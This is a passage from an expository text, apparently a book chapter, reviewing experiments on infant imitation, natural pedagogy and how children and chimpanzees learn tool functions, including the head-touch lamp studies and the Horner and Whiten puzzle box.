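The infants who did not copy still remembered what they saw. Six of the 11 non-imitators in the group with full hands pointed at the adult, often smiling or giggling, and then pressed the lamp with a hand.

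Gergely and colleagues called this rational imitation. On their reading, an infant judges efficiency twice, once for the adult and once for herself. An adult who is holding a blanket has no better way to press the lamp than with her head. The infant's hands are free, so her best method is to use her hand. An adult with free hands could have pressed the lamp more easily with her hand, so the infant infers that using the head must have some advantage. The infant's hands are also free, so the advantage should hold for her too.

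Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, found a similar pattern in younger infants using a different task. An adult walked a toy dog up to the door of a cardboard house. The dog made two short movements towards the doorway, backed away and jumped in through the chimney. The door was locked for half of the 32 infants and open for the other half. Each infant then got the dog, always with the door open.

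Thirteen of the 16 infants who had seen the open door put the dog through the chimney at least once, compared with seven of the 16 who had seen the locked door (one-tailed p = 0.03). The difference came mainly from the second of two trials, and the groups did not differ reliably after the first demonstration (p = 0.39). The infants may have needed to see the dog ignore an open door more than once before they treated the chimney as important.

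Schwier and colleagues credit infants with more understanding than Gergely and colleagues do. They think 12-month-olds understand that people choose among possible plans, and that infants this age assume there is a reason for the choice even if they can't tell what it is. The experiment doesn't require this interpretation, because an infant could explain the use of the chimney by the locked door, without considering what the adult had in mind.

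### Why copy something needless?

Rational imitation explains well why infants don't copy the head action when the adult's hands were full, but it explains less well why other infants did copy it. All of the infants in the original experiment also pressed the lamp with a hand. Nine of the 12 who used their heads had used a hand first, and it had worked every time, so they already had an easier way to light the lamp.

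Gergely and colleagues suggested that the infants may have been looking for the hidden advantage of using the forehead, or reminding the adult of her funny trick. But Jacob and Gergely (2012), in *Reasoning about Instrumental and Communicative Agency in Human Infancy*, point out that trying the head action can teach an infant only that a forehead lights the lamp too, not why it would be the more efficient choice.

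Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013), two of whom had proposed the original explanation, also point out a logical problem with it in *Beyond rational imitation*. Whether infants copy the head action can't show that the explanation is wrong, because either result counts as evidence that they assume efficiency. If they do copy it, the explanation holds that they must have assumed an unseen reason that makes the action efficient.

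### Natural pedagogy

Csibra and Gergely's answer is a theory they call natural pedagogy, which develops their proposal that teaching makes up for what an observer can't work out by watching. They think human infants are born ready to recognise signals that somebody is addressing them, such as eye contact, their own name or the sing-song speech adults use with babies. When an action comes with these signals, the infant takes it as a demonstration meant for her. She expects the adult to be showing her something new and worth knowing, and she trusts the adult enough to learn it without understanding why it works.

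The adult in the lamp experiment called the infants by name and looked at them between her actions. Király and colleagues explain the results in terms of what an infant would take such an adult to be teaching:

- *With full hands.* The infant learns that the lamp lights up and that touching it makes this happen. She can't see how touch produces light, so she takes that link on trust. The blanket explains why the adult used her head, which leaves nothing more to learn. The infant later touches the lamp in the way that is easiest for her.
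- *With free hands.* The infant learns the same two things, but nothing in the situation explains the head. She assumes that it is part of the lesson and learns a further rule, that one touches this lamp with the head. Later she presses the lamp with her hand because that is the easy way to light it, and then with her head because that is how it is done.

In this account, infants still use the efficiency principle to set aside the parts of a demonstration that the adult's circumstances explain, but they do not require the remaining parts to be efficient.

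This reading fits the order of the infants' actions better than the original one does, and it changes what they are supposed to have learned. The infants know that a hand lights the lamp, so they don't need the head action as a method. They seem to pick it up as a convention. Király and colleagues compare it to cutlery. Eating with one's hands is easier, and children prefer it, but in many cultures they have to learn that people use a fork. The same trust could help children learn to use objects whose workings really are hidden, and it may contribute to older children's habit of copying useless steps.

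Another experiment, by Egyed, Király and Gergely, tested whether communication makes infants treat what they see as generally true. As Jacob and Gergely describe it, 18-month-olds watched an adult look pleased at one new object and disgusted at another. A second adult then came in and asked for one of the objects without looking at either. If the first adult had addressed the toddlers before showing her feelings, they reliably gave the second adult the object the first had liked. If she had ignored them, they did not, though they still gave her that object when she asked for one herself. They seem to have treated her expressions as information about the objects when she had addressed them, and about her own taste when she had not.

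### When nobody addresses the infant

If natural pedagogy explains why infants copy the head action, whether the adult's hands are free should matter only when she is addressing the infant. Király and colleagues tested this with 69 14-month-olds. Half of them saw the usual demonstration, with the adult looking at them and saying their names. The others were playing with a parent about two metres from the table when a stranger came in and gave the demonstration without looking at them or speaking to them. She rang a buzzer to get their attention, and a hidden light signalled when they were watching. In each version, the adult's hands were free for about half of the infants and full for the rest. All the infants got the lamp ten minutes later.

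When the adult had addressed them, 11 of 17 infants copied the head action if her hands had been free, and 4 of 17 if they had been full. When she had ignored them, 5 of 17 copied it if her hands had been free, and 8 of 18 if they had been full. The effect of her hands depended significantly on whether she had addressed the infants (p = 0.012).

Király and colleagues' summary, that infants copied the odd action only after a communicative demonstration, is stronger than their counts support. Thirteen of the 35 infants the adult had ignored also used their heads, compared with 15 of the 34 she had addressed. Only the difference between free and full hands was limited to the communicative version. Since no infant in Meltzoff's control group had used the head to light the box, the 13 ignored infants had probably learned something from watching a stranger who paid them no attention, and natural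 pedagogy does not explain what they learned.

Some of these head actions may not have been imitation. Of the 28 infants who made a head action, only three touched the lamp with the forehead on their first attempt. Ten used the mouth, four the nose and three a cheek, while the other eight only brought their heads close. Király and colleagues conclude that infants had learned the rule "touch it with the head" and carried it out in their own way. This is reasonable for noses and cheeks, but one-year-olds put many things in their mouths without a demonstration, so a count that includes mouths may overstate how much the infants copied.

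Király and colleagues then asked whether communication alone is enough to make infants copy an action. In a second experiment, the adult addressed 14 infants in the usual way and bent forward with her hands free, but stopped about two centimetres above the lamp, which stayed dark. Only one infant copied her. Infants seem to copy an odd movement only when they can see it as a way to produce an effect, since more of them should have bowed to the lamp if they simply did whatever a friendly adult showed them. The teleological stance therefore remains central to the account, because infants must identify a goal before they can learn an arbitrary means to it.

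The same experiment tested whether infants copy to please the adult who demonstrated the action or to feel close to her. Infants who had seen the lamp light up came back a week later. Nine of 13 used their heads with the demonstrator in the room, and nine of 18 did with only a parent there. The difference was not reliable, so infants don't need the demonstrator present to copy her, but groups of this size could easily miss a moderate social effect. Király had earlier found a social effect with a harder task, in which 93% of infants tried to use a tool when its demonstrator was present and 65% when she was absent.

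### Posture and a distracting blanket

Two groups of critics think the infants were not reasoning about the adult's hands. Both offer explanations that don't involve efficiency or teaching.

Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed in 2011 that the explanation is motor resonance, in which seeing an action activates the observer's own motor program for it. An infant who bends down to a lamp has to put her hands on the table for balance. The adult with free hands had them on the table, so the infants saw a posture they could match. The adult holding a blanket did not have her hands on the table, so her movement did not activate a motor program in the infants.

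To separate this from rational imitation, Paulus and colleagues varied what the adult did with her hands. *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues, 2012) summarises the results. Infants rarely copied the head action when the adult held her free hands up in the air, but often copied it when she held a soft ball in each hand. Rational imitation predicts the reverse in both cases. Infants also rarely copied her when a large button held the blanket closed and her hands were free underneath it.

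In a companion study, Paulus and colleagues kept the buttoned blanket but had the adult first try to turn on the lamp with her hand. The lamp stayed dark, then lit up when she used her head. An infant looking for an effective method now had a strong reason to copy the head action, but few infants did.

Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, defend rational imitation against the results with the button. They argue that hands under a blanket may look busy, and that infants may not understand what a button does. The adult had shown that she could use her hands, for example by moving her chair, but infants might not have connected this with what she did next. These points are fair, but their answer to the failed hand press is less convincing. They note that the lamp was off when infants received it, so those who tried it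 by hand may have thought it was broken. But the demonstration had already shown that a hand doesn't work and a head does. Their reply also doesn't explain the raised hands or the balls.

Beisert and colleagues argue that the blanket distracts infants. An adult wrapped up to the neck is a strange sight, and an infant who is looking at the blanket may not notice what she does with her head. They tested this with 58 infants aged 14 months. For one group, the adult was already wrapped in the blanket during a five-minute warm-up, while she kicked a ball with the infant. If infants imitate rationally, this group should copy her rarely, because they had even more time to see that she couldn't use her hands. If the blanket distracts infants, this group should copy her often, because they were used to it by then. For another group, the adult's hands were free, but she put two boxes with red smiley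 faces on the table.

The table shows how many infants copied the head action in these experiments.

| Experiment | Hands free | Hands full |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues | 9 of 13 | 3 of 14 |
| Király and colleagues, adult addresses infant | 11 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| Király and colleagues, adult ignores infant | 5 of 17 | 8 of 18 |
| Beisert and colleagues, usual demonstration | 10 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
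| Beisert and colleagues, blanket already familiar | – | 11 of 15 |
| Beisert and colleagues, smiley faces on the table | 8 of 15 | – |

The original finding is solid. Across the three versions with the usual demonstration, 30 of 44 infants copied the head action when the demonstrator's hands were free, compared with 11 of 45 when they were full. Researchers disagree about what explains the difference.

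The result with the familiar blanket is the most damaging for rational imitation. The adult's hands were full and the infants had every opportunity to notice, yet 11 of 15 copied the head action. The result is just as damaging for motor resonance, since her hands were away from the table. The smiley faces provide weaker evidence, because although fewer infants copied the head action with the faces there than after the usual demonstration with free hands, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

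Király and colleagues reply to both rival explanations with their first experiment, in which the infants whom the adult ignored saw the same postures and the same blanket as the infants she addressed. If posture or distraction were responsible, the ignored infants should also have copied more when her hands were free, but they copied slightly less. Király and colleagues add that infants watched the adult for about equally long whether or not they later copied her. That point is weak because an infant who stares at the blanket is also looking at the adult.

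The reply doesn't explain why infants copied the head action of an adult whose blanket was familiar. Natural pedagogy predicts that they would use their hands, because the blanket still explained why she used her head. A defender could suggest that after five minutes of play with somebody who kicked the ball instead of throwing it, infants thought that not using hands was part of the game, but this would need a separate test.

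Both rival explanations have trouble accounting for the toy dog results. The dog made the same movements whether the door was open or locked, and a locked door is not obviously more distracting than an open one. The adult's posture didn't have to change either. However, the difference between the open-door and locked-door conditions came almost entirely from the second trial, and no single explanation so far covers all of these results.

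### Is rational imitation too hard for infants?

Paulus also raises a conceptual objection in *Is It Rational to Assume that Infants Imitate Rationally?* (2012). He argues that an infant could imitate rationally only if she could perceive what another person can and cannot do, reason about her own body and other people's, and think about what somebody could have done instead. He thinks one-year-olds have none of these abilities.

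He cites a study of children's ability to judge what others can do, in which he and Chris Moore asked children to choose a helper. The children could pick a tall or a short person to fetch something from a high cupboard, or a person with one hand or two to carry a basket with two handles. Children of two and a half found such choices difficult. Similarly, some researchers report that chimpanzees imitate rationally, but in experiments by Vonk and Subiaul, the chimpanzees couldn't tell which of two people was physically able to push a food tray towards them.

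Choosing a helper is probably harder than noticing that someone's hands are full, because the child has to compare two people and imagine a task that neither has begun. An infant who can't choose a helper may therefore still notice full hands. The requirement to think about alternatives is harder to dismiss, because judging an action inefficient requires some idea of a better one. In the barrier experiments, infants could see the straight path, but an infant who watches a woman switch on a lamp with her forehead has to imagine the hand press.

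Natural pedagogy doesn't avoid this objection, because it requires infants to make the same comparison. According to Király and colleagues, infants learn the head action because they can see that the demonstrator's hands were free, so full hands can't explain it.

### How natural pedagogy has held up

The theory applies to much more than lamps, and some of the evidence for it has become less secure. In one of its central findings, Yoon, Johnson and Csibra reported in 2008 that being addressed changes what nine-month-olds remember about an object. In their videos, a woman either greeted the infant and pointed at a new object, or ignored the infant and reached for it. Screens then hid the object for a few seconds. When they opened, infants who had been greeted looked longer if a different object had appeared, while the others looked longer if the object had moved. Natural pedagogy predicts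 this result because an object's appearance, unlike its location, helps an infant recognise others of its kind.

Silverstein, Gliga and colleagues (2019), in *Probing communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants*, made two preregistered attempts to replicate this, changing the method for the second on Csibra's advice. Neither reproduced the result, and they found moderate evidence of no effect. In the first attempt, only six of 24 infants showed the original pattern, and after the reach infants looked *least* when the object had moved. An earlier study by Okumura and colleagues, with a live adult, partly reproduced the result. Infants the adult looked at noticed only a change of object, but the others noticed changes of both object and location. Communication may therefore make infants worse at remembering a location without making them better at remembering the object.

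Silverstein and colleagues also tracked the infants' eyes, and found that they looked more at the woman's face when she addressed them and more at her hand when she did not. This effect on looking is clear, but it is harder to establish whether infants also take being addressed as a sign that they are about to learn something general. Researchers disagree even about the simpler question of whether infants need such signals to follow an adult's gaze to an object. Senju and Csibra found that six-month-olds did so only after eye contact or infant-directed speech, but two later studies cited by Silverstein and colleagues question this.

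The evidence on imitation is more favourable. *The development of social learning* (2024), a review, lists studies in which addressing children led them to copy more. For example, infants of 8 to 13 months were more likely to use a tool successfully after a demonstration addressed to them. The review also describes a simpler way the signals could help. In one study, 18-month-olds imitated a sequence of actions better when the signals marked where one step ended and the next began. An adult who looks up and says a child's name may only be telling her when to pay attention.

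Better attention would lead infants to copy more of everything they see, so it would not easily explain why being addressed increased copying in the experiment by Király and colleagues when the adult's hands were free but not when they were full. That pattern is the best evidence that infants interpret a demonstration differently when it is meant for them, but it rests on about 17 infants in each group. The two versions also differed in more than communication, because the infants whom the adult ignored sat twice as far from the lamp and had their parents to play with.

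Pinkham and Jaswal found in 2011 that infants who already knew how an object worked did not adopt a less efficient method, even when an adult demonstrated it clearly. Király and colleagues think this fits their theory, because an infant doesn't expect a lesson about an object she can already use. The result fits equally well with a simple preference for whatever method has worked before. In the lamp experiments, by contrast, infants saw the adult's method before they had a chance to find their own.

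## Tools whose workings are hidden

The infants who watched a woman press a lamp with her forehead didn't know how a touch produces light, but they knew an easier way to touch something. With many tools, an observer can't even compare the action with an easier one. Suppose a man who has never seen a remote control watches a friend pick one up, point it across the room and press it with her thumb. It clicks, a tiny red light on it comes on, and a television starts showing a football match.

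According to Hernik and Csibra's *Functional understanding facilitates learning about tools in human children* (2009), an observer trying to understand what a tool is for has to work out how its physical features lead to the outcome, which parts of the handling matter, and which of the many results the user wants. A remote control hides all of this. Suppose a man who has never seen one watches a friend use it to turn on a television. He can't say whether pressing it was efficient, because he doesn't know what else would have turned on the television. He can't tell whether she had to point it or only press it. If he has never seen a television either, he might think she wanted to make a red light come on.

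How much an observer loses depends on what is still in view:

- *The outcome is visible but the mechanism is hidden.* The television comes on. The observer has a candidate for the goal but no idea why the action led to it.
- *The mechanism is visible but the outcome is delayed or absent.* A boy props up one side of a crate with a stick, ties a string to the stick and scatters seeds underneath. No bird comes. An observer who understands how the crate would fall can still work out what the boy is hoping for.
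- *Both are hidden.* A woman stirs a spoonful of white powder into a jar, closes the lid and leaves. An observer who doesn't recognise the powder has nothing to reason from.

Infants' responses in earlier experiments fit this division. Twelve-month-olds who watched a chase could expect a catch they had never seen, because they could follow how chasing would lead to catching. When an adult bent towards a lamp that stayed dark, infants could see neither a mechanism nor an outcome, and almost none copied her. Whether a mechanism is hidden also depends on who is watching. An adult can easily see how the boy's trap works, but a baby who knows nothing about strings may not.

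According to Hernik and Csibra, people can find out what a tool is for by examining what it is good for, watching what others use it for, or learning what its maker designed it for. Even young children can judge what simple objects are good for. Sixteen-month-olds crossing a narrow bridge, for instance, behave differently depending on whether the handrail is rigid or wobbly. Nobody can tell what a remote control does from its shape and stiffness, but a child can watch someone use it. If she can treat the result she sees as the goal, she can learn what the device does without knowing how it works.

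### Two flowerpots and a banana

A torch and a remote control are both held in the hand and worked by pressing a button, but people know they have different functions. Hernik and Csibra (2015), in *Infants learn enduring functions of novel tools from action demonstrations*, tested whether infants can learn such a difference from the results alone. They showed 16 infants, aged 13.5 months, films of a banana standing on a table between two unfamiliar objects. The objects were upside-down flowerpots, one blue and ceramic, the other pink and plastic with a tube on top.

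In each film, a pair of hands lifted one pot, covered a banana with it, twisted it 45 degrees and back, and put it back in its place. One pot changed an unpeeled banana into a peeled one, and the other did the reverse. The infants saw each pot used four times.

Hernik and Csibra made the link between tool and result arbitrary. The hands made the same movements in the same spot with both pots, and neither pot had a blade or moving part that could explain what it did. For half of the infants the blue pot peeled bananas, and for the others it restored peeled ones. During the films, a woman who had chatted with the infant before the session said in Hungarian, in the lilting voice adults use with babies, "Hello baby, hello. I will show you something."

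The test films were silent and started with the banana already covered, so the infants couldn't know what state it was in. The hands twisted the pot and lifted it, revealing the banana either in the state this pot had always produced or in the other one. Twelve of the 16 infants looked longer at the mismatch (p = 0.018). They had learned which result went with which pot, though they couldn't have worked it out from the pots or the movements.

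This may be close to the earliest age at which the method works. In a pilot study, 16 infants of about 12 months instead looked longer at the match (19.5 seconds) than at the mismatch (14.6 seconds), but the difference was not reliable. The older infants in that group were more likely to look longer at the mismatch, although the group's ages spanned less than a month.

Infants might simply have learned that a peeled banana tends to appear near the blue pot, without connecting it to anyone's goal. To test this, Hernik and Csibra showed another 16 infants films in which the banana didn't change. One pot always covered and uncovered a peeled banana, and the other an unpeeled one. Each pot went with the same final state as before, and more consistently, since the infants never saw it near a banana in the other state. If infants were only learning what appears together, these pairings should have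 been easier to learn. But only six of the 16 looked longer at the mismatch, and the two groups differed reliably (p = 0.024).

### Efficiency that nobody can check

Hernik and Csibra conclude that infants connect a tool with an end state only if they can see that state as the goal of the action. The two researchers accept, however, that the infants couldn't judge whether twisting a flowerpot is an efficient way to peel a banana. The infants could judge the smaller steps, such as carrying the pot over and covering the banana with it, but they couldn't see how any of these steps removed the skin. For them, the whole action therefore neither satisfied nor violated the efficiency principle.

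If the infants treated the peeled banana as a goal anyway, the principle must be more permissive than usually stated. An outcome seems to count as a goal here unless the observer can see that the action was wasteful. This allows infants to learn from actions they don't understand, but it also means that many more outcomes count as goals.

When a tool's mechanism is hidden, an observer can still ask what would have happened if nobody had done anything. If the banana was already peeled, covering it with a pot can't have been how someone got a peeled banana, and the observer can work this out without knowing anything about the pot. This reasoning fails when an action is meant to prevent a change. Someone who puts fresh milk in a fridge still has fresh milk the next day, and an observer who doesn't know that milk goes sour would see no point in putting it there.

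The unchanged bananas leave another explanation open. An associative theory could hold that infants link actions to changes, because a change is what makes something an effect. On this view, the infants learned that the blue pot makes bananas peeled, without attributing a goal to anyone. Hernik and Csibra cite a study by Biro, Verschoor and Coenen that counts against this. Twelve-month-olds saw a hand lift the lid of a container and then grasp a toy. They remembered which toy it was if it had been inside the container, but not if it had been outside, where lifting the lid didn't help. The hand ended up holding a toy in both cases, so the usefulness of the earlier step affected what infants learned. But these infants could see how a lid blocks access to a toy. Nobody has shown the same effect for a tool whose workings are hidden, and doing so would require films in which a pot peels a banana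 by accident.

### When the tool does the wrong thing

The woman's voice in the films also made a difference. For a third group of infants, a stranger spoke in a flat, adult tone, beginning with "Good day, ladies and gentlemen." These infants looked longer at the mismatch in the first pair of test films but not in the second. The first pair included a film in which a pot produced the wrong effect, and Hernik and Csibra suspected that this single counterexample had made the infants give up what they had learned.

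They checked this with 32 new infants. Half heard the friendly voice and half heard the stranger's. Between the eight demonstrations and the test, the infants watched a silent film in which one of the pots produced the wrong result once.

| What infants saw | Voice speaks to the infant | Looked longer at the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Banana changes | Yes | 12 of 16 |
| Banana stays the same | Yes | 6 of 16 |
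| Banana changes, first pair of tests | No | 12 of 16 |
| Banana changes, second pair (same infants) | No | 5 of 16 |
| Banana changes, then one counterexample | Yes | 11 of 16 |
| Banana changes, then one counterexample | No | 4 of 16 |

After the counterexample, the infants who had heard the friendly voice still looked longer when a pot did the wrong thing, while the others did not. The difference between the groups was reliable (p = 0.016). The evidence that the first group kept its expectation is weaker, with p = 0.042 on one test and 0.093 on another that makes fewer assumptions about the data.

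Natural pedagogy predicts this pattern because an infant who thinks she is being taught something generally true about the pot can disregard one odd result, whereas an infant who merely sees a stranger use it learns only what happened on those occasions. However, the two soundtracks differed in melody, words and speaker, so a familiar voice may have helped the infants learn even if they didn't take the films as a lesson. Both groups watched the demonstrations for about the same length of time, but that doesn't show they learned equally well.

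The infants who kept their expectation behaved as a sensible learner would, because a pot that has peeled four bananas and then restored one is still more likely than not to peel the next. Surprisingly, the infants whose behavior needs explaining are those who dropped the expectation after a single exception. They seem to have had little confidence in it.

### From a goal to a function

Hernik and Csibra use these results to explain how people come to think of tools as *for* something. In their account, a tool's function is its lasting disposition to bring about a particular goal when somebody uses it. The function stays with the tool, whereas an agent has a goal only on a particular occasion. Someone who switches on a kettle no longer has the goal of getting hot water once she has it, but the kettle is still for boiling water when it is in a cupboard, broken or holding a door open. Adults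 also ascribe this function to kettles in general, and usually expect a tool to have one main function even if it could do other jobs.

An observer can therefore infer a tool's function from an action without knowing how the tool works. She takes the visible result to be the user's goal, then treats that goal as the object's function. The flowerpot experiments support this for the particular pots the infants saw, over a few minutes. They don't show that infants would expect another blue pot to do the same, or that they would remember the pot's function the next day.

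Conversely, some animals seem to understand how a tool works without thinking of it as being for a particular job. In their 2009 review, Hernik and Csibra describe cotton-top tamarins, small monkeys that don't use tools in the wild. When the monkeys choose a tool in an experiment, they consider its shape and material and ignore its colour. But even after long training with one tool, they switch freely to any other that works. Hernik and Csibra found no evidence that any nonhuman species thinks of tools as having lasting functions, as humans do. They add that researchers have often tested apes with human demonstrators, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage.

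### The ball and the flickering cube

The infants in the flowerpot study were more than a year old and had seen adults use hundreds of objects. Adibpour and Hochmann looked for a simpler version of the ability in eight-month-olds, measuring surprise by how much the infants' pupils widened (*Infants' understanding of the causal power of agents and tools*).

Two initial experiments tested whether infants infer a hidden physical cause. When a ball started moving for no visible reason, the infants inferred that something had hit it out of sight. Adibpour and Hochmann then used an event that physical intuition can't explain. An agent launched a ball behind a screen, and after a short delay, a cube at the far end of the screen began to flicker. The infants saw this repeatedly, but on rare occasions the screen was absent and they could see whether the ball touched the cube or stopped short of it.

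Infants' pupils widened more when the ball stopped short of the cube. They had apparently assumed that the ball made the cube flicker by touching it, although a screen had always blocked their view. In the last experiment, an inanimate sphere rather than the agent launched the ball, and the difference in pupil widening disappeared. Adibpour and Hochmann conclude that infants think a ball can cause an arbitrary change in another object only if an intentional agent gives it this power.

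The infants can't have known how a ball makes a cube flicker, because this only happens in animations. They seem to have represented that somebody acts on an object, the object touches something else, and that thing changes, but not how the contact produces the change. An infant who represents events this way can recognise a tool, and expect it to work again, long before she understands how it works.

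The outline includes one assumption about mechanisms, that the tool has to make contact. This assumption also seems to matter to three-month-olds, who responded to the efficiency of a reach when a touch lit up a ball but not when the hand stopped short of it. The assumption works for spoons and sticks, but an infant who applied it to a remote control would wrongly conclude that the remote can't turn on the television.

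Infants may have paid less attention to the whole scene when no agent was in it, which could also explain why the sphere had no effect. A similar result with toddlers makes this less likely. In an experiment described in *Mind the Gap*, a block moved towards a base and a toy aeroplane was set off. Toddlers who couldn't see how the block had started moving looked longer when it stopped short of the base but the aeroplane moved anyway, and when it reached the base but nothing happened. Toddlers who saw the block start by itself didn't distinguish between these events. The toddlers who succeeded had seen less of the block's movement, so a richer display can't explain their success. With the start hidden, they could suppose that someone had pushed the block. In *Secret Agents*, Saxe, Tenenbaum and Carey (2005) had found that infants of 10 and 12 months make such inferences. They expect a human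 hand, not another object, to be the original cause of an object's motion, and they can infer a hidden agent without direct evidence of one.

These findings contrast with the experiments on jumping circles, where infants attributed goals to a ball they had seen something else knock into motion. Every obstacle and path was visible, so the infants could judge efficiency regardless of what had started the movement. They couldn't judge efficiency with the flickering cube, and may have relied on who was acting instead. But the pupil study measures what infants think caused the flicker, so it doesn't show that they thought the agent *wanted* the cube to flicker.

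### One demonstration

Slightly older children can show what they think a tool is for by which one they choose. Casler and Kelemen (2005), in *Young children's rapid learning about artifacts*, introduced two- to four-year-olds to two new tools that looked different but had identical ends. The experimenter pushed one into a slot in a box, and a light came on. She never used the other, but she praised it, pointed out that the ends were the same size and let the child put it into a similar slot in its holder. She then asked which tool the child needed to turn on the light and which to crush a cracker, though either tool could do both jobs. She asked again one to three days later.

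The children mostly chose the demonstrated tool for the light and the other one for the cracker. In an earlier experiment with a tool that launched a foam toy from a tube, older children and adults also went back to the demonstrated tool, even when it was harder to reach or in a tightly closed container. Casler and Kelemen then tried a simpler version with younger toddlers in *Reasoning about artifacts at 24 months* (2007). The demonstrated tool rang a bell, and the other task was to crush a nest of dried pasta. The table shows how often each group chose the demonstrated tool, with chance at 50%.

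| Group | Number | Demonstrated task | Task | Other task (crushing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 24 | Ringing a bell | 75% | 71% |
| 2 years (average 31 months) | 16 | Turning on a light | 77% | 31% |
| 3 years | 16 | Turning on a light | 86% | 34% |
| 4 years | 16 | Turning on a light | 86% | 23% |
| 4 years | 18 | Launching a toy | 76% | 50% |
| 5 years | 18 | Launching a toy | 76% | 47% |
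| Adults | 16 | Launching a toy | 90% | 13% |

Most children chose an unfamiliar toy over a familiar one, so they didn't just prefer what they knew. When the adult picked one of two crayons, 88% of the two-year-olds picked the other, so they weren't copying everything she did either. When asked which tool their teacher would need, children gave much the same answers as for themselves, even though the teacher had missed the demonstration. They seem to have regarded the function as a fact about the tool that anyone could know. Casler and Kelemen think the four- and five-year-olds in the toy-launching experiment chose at chance for the crackers because the experimenter asked them eight similar questions in a row, and children often take a repeated question as a hint to change their answer.

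The children had good evidence that the tools were interchangeable, but they still treated one of them as the right one. This means that children don't assign a function to a tool by judging what would work. Once they have linked an object to a goal, they keep that link even when they see that a different object would work just as well.

The results for 24-month-olds are harder to interpret. The toddlers returned to the bell-ringing tool days later, and did so equally often with a new experimenter, but they also used it to crush pasta. Casler and Kelemen conclude that toddlers of this age give a tool a lasting function that doesn't exclude others. A simpler explanation, that the toddlers learned only that this tool works, fits the results about equally well.

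The 13.5-month-olds with the flowerpots kept two tools and two results apart, which makes them seem more capable than the toddlers, but the tasks differed. The infants had seen what each pot did, and the results were opposites. The toddlers had seen one tool succeed and knew nothing about the other, and a tool that rings bells may well crush pasta too. The infants also only had to notice a wrong result, whereas the toddlers had to decide what to do.

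### Where a visible result misleads

When a tool's mechanism is hidden, a visible result still gives the observer a likely goal and helps her pick out the right tool next time. But it shows only that something the user did was enough, not which parts of the handling mattered. The observer can sometimes get around this by copying the handling. *Observational Learning and Generalization in Infant Grasps of Novel Tools* reports that infants tended to pick up an unfamiliar tool by its narrow end, and were more likely to get a puzzle box to work after briefly seeing an adult hold the wide end than after seeing a grip that involved no tool. The paper suggests that the unexpected grip made them pay more attention to their own grip. They could benefit from seeing it whether or not they understood why it helped.

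The flowerpot films were also easier for infants to interpret than real tools are, because the pots went back where they came from and only the banana had changed. A dishwasher cleans plates, but it also warms the kitchen, hums and uses up soap. Someone who understands the machine knows that there are easier ways to warm a kitchen, so warmth is unlikely to be the goal. To someone who doesn't, any of these results could be the goal, and watching the machine run again won't help, because repetition can rule out coincidences but not by-products, which occur every time.

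When an action has more than one result, infants may take the goal to be the result that fits a familiar kind of action. In *Minimal Cues of Possession Transfer Compel Infants to Ascribe the Goal of Giving*, a blue figure moved through a narrow corridor, pushed an object out of the way and arrived at a second object. Its goal could have been either to move the first object or to reach the second. For some infants the first object landed beside another thing, and for others it landed beside a second, motionless figure. The paper concludes that the presence of a possible recipient is enough to make infants see giving. This is often a good guess, but an agent that only wanted to clear its path would have made the same movement. If the object came to rest beside somebody by chance, the infant would mistake a by-product for the goal.

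The result of an accident isn't a goal. If someone leans against a wall and the lights go on, an observer who knows about switches can see that her shoulder happened to hit one. An observer who has never seen a switch might decide that leaning is how one turns on the lights. Casler and Kelemen leave open whether children would attach an accidental result to a tool as readily as an intended one. They had children put two tools into similar slots, and the children gave a function only to the tool the adult had used on purpose, so moving a tool this way isn't enough for children to give it a function. Other clues can help observers recognize an accident. A person who didn't mean to do something often looks surprised and is unlikely to do it eight times. Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello reported in 1998 that infants of 14 to 18 months imitate intended and accidental actions differently. These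 clues don't depend on efficiency, so observers can still use them when the mechanism is hidden.

Incompetent users are a worse problem because their actions are intentional. In a study by DiYanni and Kelemen that Casler and Kelemen describe, an absent-minded adult picked up a good tool, acted as if this were a mistake and deliberately exchanged it for a plainly worse one. Many two- and three-year-olds then chose the worse tool, even after a delay. They gave more weight to her intention than to what they could see. By four, children are harder to mislead. In later work by DiYanni and Kelemen, which Hernik and Csibra review, four-year-olds wouldn't crush cookies with cotton pom-poms, although an adult had done so and had introduced the pom-poms as made for the job.

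Those children could correct the adult because anyone can see that a pom-pom is too soft to crush a cookie. Observers can't check a method this way when the mechanism is hidden. They may notice if the method often fails, and toddlers imitate less exactly when an action works only half the time. But if a wasteful method always works, the observer sees no sign that anything is wrong. If the user is also friendly and speaks to the child, the flowerpot results suggest that the child will hold on to what they learned even after the tool has once done something else.

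## The puzzle box and the copying of useless steps

An observer who can see inside a device can check whether each step of a demonstration does anything. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) tested whether chimpanzees and young children do this, using two puzzle boxes that were identical except that one was opaque and the other transparent.

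Each box had a hole in the top, covered by a bolt, and a hole in the front, covered by a small door. A human demonstrator tapped the bolt with a stick, removed it and poked the stick into the top hole, where it only hit a barrier. She then opened the door, put the stick into the front hole and pulled out a reward. The steps at the top were useless, but an observer could see this only if the box was transparent.

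Twelve chimpanzees aged two to six took part at a sanctuary in Uganda, and 16 children aged three and four at nurseries in Scotland. Half of each group started with the opaque box and half with the transparent one, and then they switched. The table gives the median share of stick insertions that went into the useless top hole.

| Group | Number | Opaque box | Transparent box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 6 | 59% | 6% |
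| Chimpanzees, transparent box first | 6 | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 8 | 71% | 80% |
| Children, transparent box first | 8 | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees who started with the opaque box copied the useless step, then mostly stopped copying it once they could see inside (p = 0.03). The children copied it with both boxes.

The two boxes differed only in whether the chimpanzees could see what each step did, so this explains why they copied differently. The demonstrator performed the same steps, the barrier was in the same place, and a black tube hid the reward in both boxes, so the chimpanzees couldn't aim for food they could see. The difference in copying appeared on the first attempt, before they could have learned by trial and error that the top hole was useless. Chimpanzees who started with the transparent box mostly kept ignoring the top hole when the box was opaque, presumably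 because they now knew what was inside.

Two further tests checked whether the chimpanzees understood enough to work this out. They usually chose a rake that would touch a piece of food over one that would miss it (80% correct), and they usually chose food they could reach over food behind a transparent barrier (75% correct).

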